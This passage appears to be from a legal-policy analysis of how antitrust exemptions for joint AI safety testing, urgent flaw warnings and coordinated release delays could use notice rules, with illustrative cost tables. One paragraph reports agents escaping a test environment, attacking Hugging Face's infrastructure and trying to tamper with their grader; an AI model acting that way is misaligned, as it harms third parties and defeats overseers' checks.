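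Loss and colleagues also found that block exemptions suit agreements with a very high expected benefit, and bans suit those with a very low one. Exchanging jailbreaks may well belong in the first group. Coordinated delay belongs in neither, because its benefit varies too much from case to case: a delay might prevent a disaster, or it might only protect two companies' sales.

### What waiting costs, and what not waiting costs

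A simple comparison helps to show when prior notice is worth its cost:

- **Prior notice** costs the days lost, multiplied by the value of a day, plus the authority's time.
- **Later clearance** costs the chance that an agreement is harmful, multiplied by the harm done before someone stops it, plus the value of tests that developers abandon because they fear refusal.

The table covers four situations, with amounts in millions of dollars. All the inputs are guesses. The authority is assumed to take 14 days to check a plan, far less than the Justice Department's target of 60 to 90 days, to spend $100,000 on each check, and to catch every harmful plan beforehand. Developers with advance clearance are assumed to abandon no plans.

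| Situation | Value lost per day of waiting | Total cost of prior notice | Expected harm | Expected loss from abandoned work | Total cost of later clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine testing of released models | 0.02 | **0.38** | 1% of 2 | 2% of 2 | **0.06** |
| Testing before release | 0.1 | **1.5** | 5% of 20 | 10% of 10 | **2.0** |
| Urgent shared flaw | 1 | **14.1** | 2% of 20 | 10% of 50 | **5.4** |
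| Coordinated delay | 0.5 | **7.1** | 30% of 90 | 20% of 50 | **37** |

For a single routine test, prior notice costs about six times as much as later clearance. The chance of a harmful agreement would have to rise from 1% to more than 17% for prior notice to cost less. Letting one notice cover several tests is a much easier way to achieve this. If a single check covers seven tests, prior notice costs about $54,000 per test, slightly less than later clearance.

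For testing before release, prior notice costs only $500,000 less than later clearance. Prior notice becomes the more expensive option if the authority takes 20 days to decide, or if good safeguards cut the chance of harm from 5% to 2%, because later clearance then costs only $1.4 million. If the authority catches only half of the harmful plans, the two approaches cost the same. The comparison therefore depends more on how the authority and the developers behave than on the timing rule. A slow decision can also go out of date. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. A 90-day review would take up about three-quarters of that time.

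The figures for an urgent flaw are based on the earlier example, in which a $50 million warning loses $30 million of its value over a month. Prior notice would cost less than later clearance if the authority could answer within five days. But the average loss of $1 million a day is misleading if B launches on Monday, because most of the loss then comes over the first weekend. A law that clearly protects prompt notice would also make later clearance cheaper. If it cut the chance that developers abandon the call from 10% to 2%, the cost of later clearance would fall to $1.4 million, and even a two-day wait for prior notice would cost more.

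The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests how quickly developers may need a warning. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment while running a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, and they tried to tamper with the system grading them. A developer about to run the same tests would have wanted to know that day. OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed other work, steps that involve no agreement to notify when a company takes them on its own.

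Coordinated delay is the clearest case for prior notice. Later clearance costs five times as much, mainly because the example assumes that a harmful delay costs customers $1 million a day for 90 days before anyone stops it. The 30% chance of harm is the weakest guess in the table, since there is no record of notified delays to base it on. If developers abandoned nothing under either approach, later clearance would be cheaper whenever the chance of harm was below about 8%. It would also be cheaper with the original figures if each day without the delay cost more than about $2.6 million, as it might if a dangerous model were about to launch.

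The July bill requires companies to give notice before a delay but not to wait, so they lose no days. Leaving aside any delays that developers abandoned, the cost would be $4.3 million if the Justice Department read the notice and stopped every harmful delay within 14 days, and $27.1 million if it took 90 days. Notice that takes effect at once keeps the cost of delay lowest if someone acts on it, but is a poor option if no one does.

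### The case for prior notice

Prior notice is most valuable when an authority can't undo the harm later, as when B's testers learn A's launch date. An official who read the plan first might have noticed that the testers reported to the head of product. The developers also benefit, because they learn of the problem before spending money on the test or exposing themselves to a lawsuit.

Prior notice is useful against careless plans by honest companies, which may be a more common problem in safety testing than deliberate concealment. It is much weaker against a sham delay, and the usual objection to it is that companies with something to hide won't notify.

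More awkwardly for developers, Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that the companies had an agreement. If A and B tell the government exactly what they will hold back and how they will check on each other, they have documented much of what a claimant would need to prove. The July bill keeps the notice secret, but their contract and emails would still exist as evidence. Prior notice of a delay is therefore reasonable only if the company gets substantial protection in return. The bill's defence might be enough for companies with a clear safety finding, but probably not for those acting on a general worry.

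### The case for after-the-fact notice

After-the-fact notice lets researchers act immediately and still gives the authority a record. It suits conduct whose timing can't be planned. The record is also more useful than a forecast, because the developers can describe what they tested and who saw the results.

However, the authority may hear of a short test too late to stop it. If the law also gives A and B a full exemption back to the first day, a rival that the test unlawfully harmed can't recover its losses either. The research venture law avoids this by keeping liability for actual damages. The British groceries order did not, but the conduct it covered was easier to list in advance and would probably have done less harm.

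Even a short period before notice can be risky if the law doesn't backdate protection. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement to slow down formed largely on 12 September, when the heads of the other developers endorsed the plan, and that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

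Public endorsements of an essay seem weak evidence of a binding agreement, and the suit may fail for that reason. According to Legal 500, the claimants accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that the companies are not allowed to deal with it this way. The suit still shows how quickly customers can go to court. If the companies had been given 90 days to file a notice and had waited until the last week, the notice would have come too late to help them.

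### The case for no notice

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation quoted by Just Security, argued in 2024 that cautious legal teams would not allow significant contact between ordinary employees of different developers without guidance or a safe harbour. With a clear exemption, those teams could give permission once, but if each exchange required a filing, they would have to be involved again every time.

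Some cooperation already takes place without an exemption. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the company's work with Anthropic and Google to airlines helping each other with safety. The comparison is fair for findings about flaws but less so for tests of unreleased models, because an airline can report an engine fault without showing its competitors a new aircraft.

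Without a notice requirement, no one can tell how well an exemption is working. After five years, legislators would have to decide whether to renew it based mostly on what they heard from the companies that wanted to keep it. They wouldn't know how many tests it had made possible, whether smaller developers had taken part, or whether product managers had read the results.

A power to stop harmful conduct doesn't help if the agencies never hear of the project. This is a weakness of an early draft by the Law Reform Institute, from May 2025, which Felstead describes. The draft exempted information sharing without requiring notice but would have let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. That is still a better safeguard than the July bill's, under which the Attorney General has to show that a sincere project increases the risks.

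### A graduated design

Since the best timing depends on the situation, a legislature could use three rules instead of one.

| Conduct | Notice | When it can start | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned testing | One registration, renewed each year | Released models: on filing. Unreleased models: after 14 days, unless the authority objects to the safeguards | Full exemption for testing within the registration |
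| Urgent contact about a danger | Short notice within three days of first contact | At once | Full exemption from first contact if the notice is on time; otherwise from filing |
| Coordinated delay | Notice before the delay begins | On filing, for up to 14 days; longer only with approval | Full exemption for the first 14 days and any approved extension |

The registration would describe the tests in general terms but spell out in detail the limits on what testers may see. Developers would wait 14 days before their first test of an unreleased model, with no further wait for later tests. An authority that missed the deadline would lose its chance to object in advance but could still raise concerns later. The developers' protection should not depend on a reply from the Justice Department, because the department has taken a long time to publish some research venture notices.

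The authority's silence should not count as approval of a request to delay a release. Requests would probably be few, each delay could do customers serious harm, and each company could still hold back its own model on its own if the authority was slow. The notice would have to state what triggered the delay, what would end it and who would decide. It should also include the test result that prompted the delay, so that A and B could not rely on a vague fear.

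Suppose developers A and B register on 1 March. They test each other's released models that day and start on the unreleased ones on 15 March. On 20 March they find that both unreleased models can help design a pathogen. A suspects that C, which is not part of the registration, has the same problem, and calls C that evening. A has until 23 March to send the short notice. Before agreeing to hold back their launches, A and B email the authority, which gives them until 3 April. The authority must decide by then whether they may wait longer.

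A and B would have to do more under this design than under the July bill, which requires no notice of the testing or the call to C. But they would not have to persuade a court of their exclusive purpose. They would only have to show that they stayed within the registration and sent the notices on time, which is much easier to prove from documents. A company lawyer could also advise on it quickly.

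There would still be disputes over where one rule ends and another begins. If A and B each decide after the tests to keep training for another month, and B's engineers tell A so, their independent decisions start to look like a coordinated delay. The law could reduce this risk by letting companies announce their own decisions publicly and treating private assurances between competitors as delay. Even public statements carry some risk, as the subscribers' suit shows.

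Long-term promises would be difficult too. OpenAI's charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead thinks this could amount to an unlawful agreement once another company accepts the help. Under the graduated design, OpenAI would not have to notify when it published the charter, because nobody had agreed to anything. It would have to notify before settling terms with a particular competitor. If it waited until it had stopped competing, the weeks before it notified would have no protection.

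The graduated design would be a mistake if regulators could not staff it. An authority with nobody who understood AI safeguards would let every registration through after 14 days, so developers would get a full exemption merely by registering. It would then be better for registration only to reduce the damages developers could owe, as it does under the research venture law, until the authority had enough experience.

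### How developers could abuse late clearance

The most obvious abuse is to notify only if a rival finds out. The three-day limit prevents most of this, and a notice should have no effect on a suit already filed, as under the research venture law.

A subtler abuse is to describe the conduct after seeing how it turned out. Suppose A and B talk about a jailbreak on Monday and about launch dates on Tuesday, then send a notice on Wednesday that mentions only the jailbreak. The law should protect only what the notice describes, so the talk about launch dates would not be protected. But a rival would have to learn about that talk to challenge it. A requirement to keep messages and a list of participants for several years would help, since researchers would be less willing to discuss launch dates if they knew someone might read the record.

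Companies could also declare emergencies repeatedly. If A and B declared a new danger every month and delayed models for 14 days each time, they would hold back models for 168 days a year without approval. The law could require advance approval for a second delay within 12 months, unless an independent evaluator confirmed the new danger.

These rules need a penalty. Suppose a sham emergency is worth $5 million to the companies and the authority examines one urgent notice in five closely enough to detect a sham. The penalty then has to exceed $25 million to make the sham unprofitable on average. Losing the exemption might be enough if customers could prove large losses, but they often couldn't prove what two days of improper conversation had cost them. A fine for a knowingly false notice would be more dependable. It should not apply to honest mistakes about how dangerous a flaw was, because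 the risk of a fine would lead researchers to check for too long before warning anyone.

### Smaller developers

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubt the case for a waiver because it could strengthen the largest companies. Notice rules can also favor large companies. If registering costs $50,000 in legal fees, A can easily afford it, but a start-up with six employees might decide against it. The authority could publish a standard agreement that any developer could sign and file unchanged. This would also help the larger companies, because start-ups could join their testing without negotiating.

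With public registration, smaller developers would at least know which groups exist. The authority could publish the participants' names and the kinds of danger they test for, while keeping the models and methods secret. A developer that a group turned away could then complain before customers began treating the group's tests as a requirement.

Giving small developers a general legal right to join large developers' joint testing would probably go too far, since each new member is another place from which an unreleased model could leak. A narrower duty to share serious findings with small developers would be easier to defend. Felstead also lists shared computing power for safety tests as a form of collaboration that would support smaller developers. They may need it more than access to a competitor's model.

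An independent evaluator could test everyone's models on the same terms, so that A and C would not have to deal with each other. Felstead considers coordinated pausing easier to defend if each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor than if the developers agree directly with each other. Using a shared evaluator still carries some risk, however. According to Mayer Brown, two American appeals courts that considered shared pricing software both focused on whether it pooled competitors' private information. In February 2026, Britain's competition authority opened an investigation into hotels suspected of sharing information through a common data provider. An evaluator that told A how C's next model was performing would create much the same problem. The evaluator should normally report a developer's results only to that developer, and describe shared flaws without saying whose model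 had them.

### One test, several authorities

Frontier developers sell their models around the world, and an exemption in one country does not protect them from claims in another. Suppose A and B agree to a 60-day delay that the American authority approves, and the delay costs customers $100 million. If a quarter of the loss falls on customers in the European Union, A and B could still face claims for $25 million there under Article 101. They might meet the four conditions for exemption, but the American approval would not establish that they do.

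A recent merger shows how differently authorities can treat the same conduct. According to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), the Justice Department decided not to challenge Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, but twelve states sued and obtained commitments from the company. The European Commission required Paramount to leave a joint venture, and the company gave assurances to a British minister. Joint safety testing has no established review procedure, unlike mergers in most of these jurisdictions, so developers may not even know whom to ask.

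The July bill's defence extends to similar state laws. However, California has passed a new ban on monopolisation that takes effect in 2027, according to Legal 500, and courts might have to decide whether the defence covers particular claims under it. Congress could avoid that dispute by expressly stating that the defence overrides any state competition law.

A dangerous test result may also trigger duties outside competition law. Tam notes in *United States*, a guide to American safety rules for frontier AI, that California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and that New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A and B might therefore have to report the same event to a state safety office and a federal antitrust authority, on different forms and under different secrecy rules. A common form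 would save time, but the law would have to stop a state from publishing what the federal authority had promised to keep secret. Holland & Knight also list export controls and trade secrets as legal risks. An antitrust exemption would not permit A to show an export-controlled model to B's staff abroad.

Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the dangers. A and B could cite that duty as evidence that their testing serves a recognised purpose, but it would not excuse them from Article 101 because the AI Act does not require them to test together.

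The simplest improvement would be for authorities in Washington, Brussels and London to accept the same registration, even if each applied its own law to it. The registration could include permission for them to share it only with one another. The July bill would make this difficult for notices of delay, because it would allow the Justice Department to use them only to seek an injunction. A and B would have to send copies to the other authorities themselves, and might fear that a European claimant would obtain one.

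Until authorities agree on something like this, A and B would have to plan around the strictest rules that apply to them. This is workable for testing, because keeping prices and launch dates from testers helps under every regime. Planning a delay this way is much harder. If A and B held back a model only in the United States because only American law protected their agreement, they would release it in Europe before fixing the danger.
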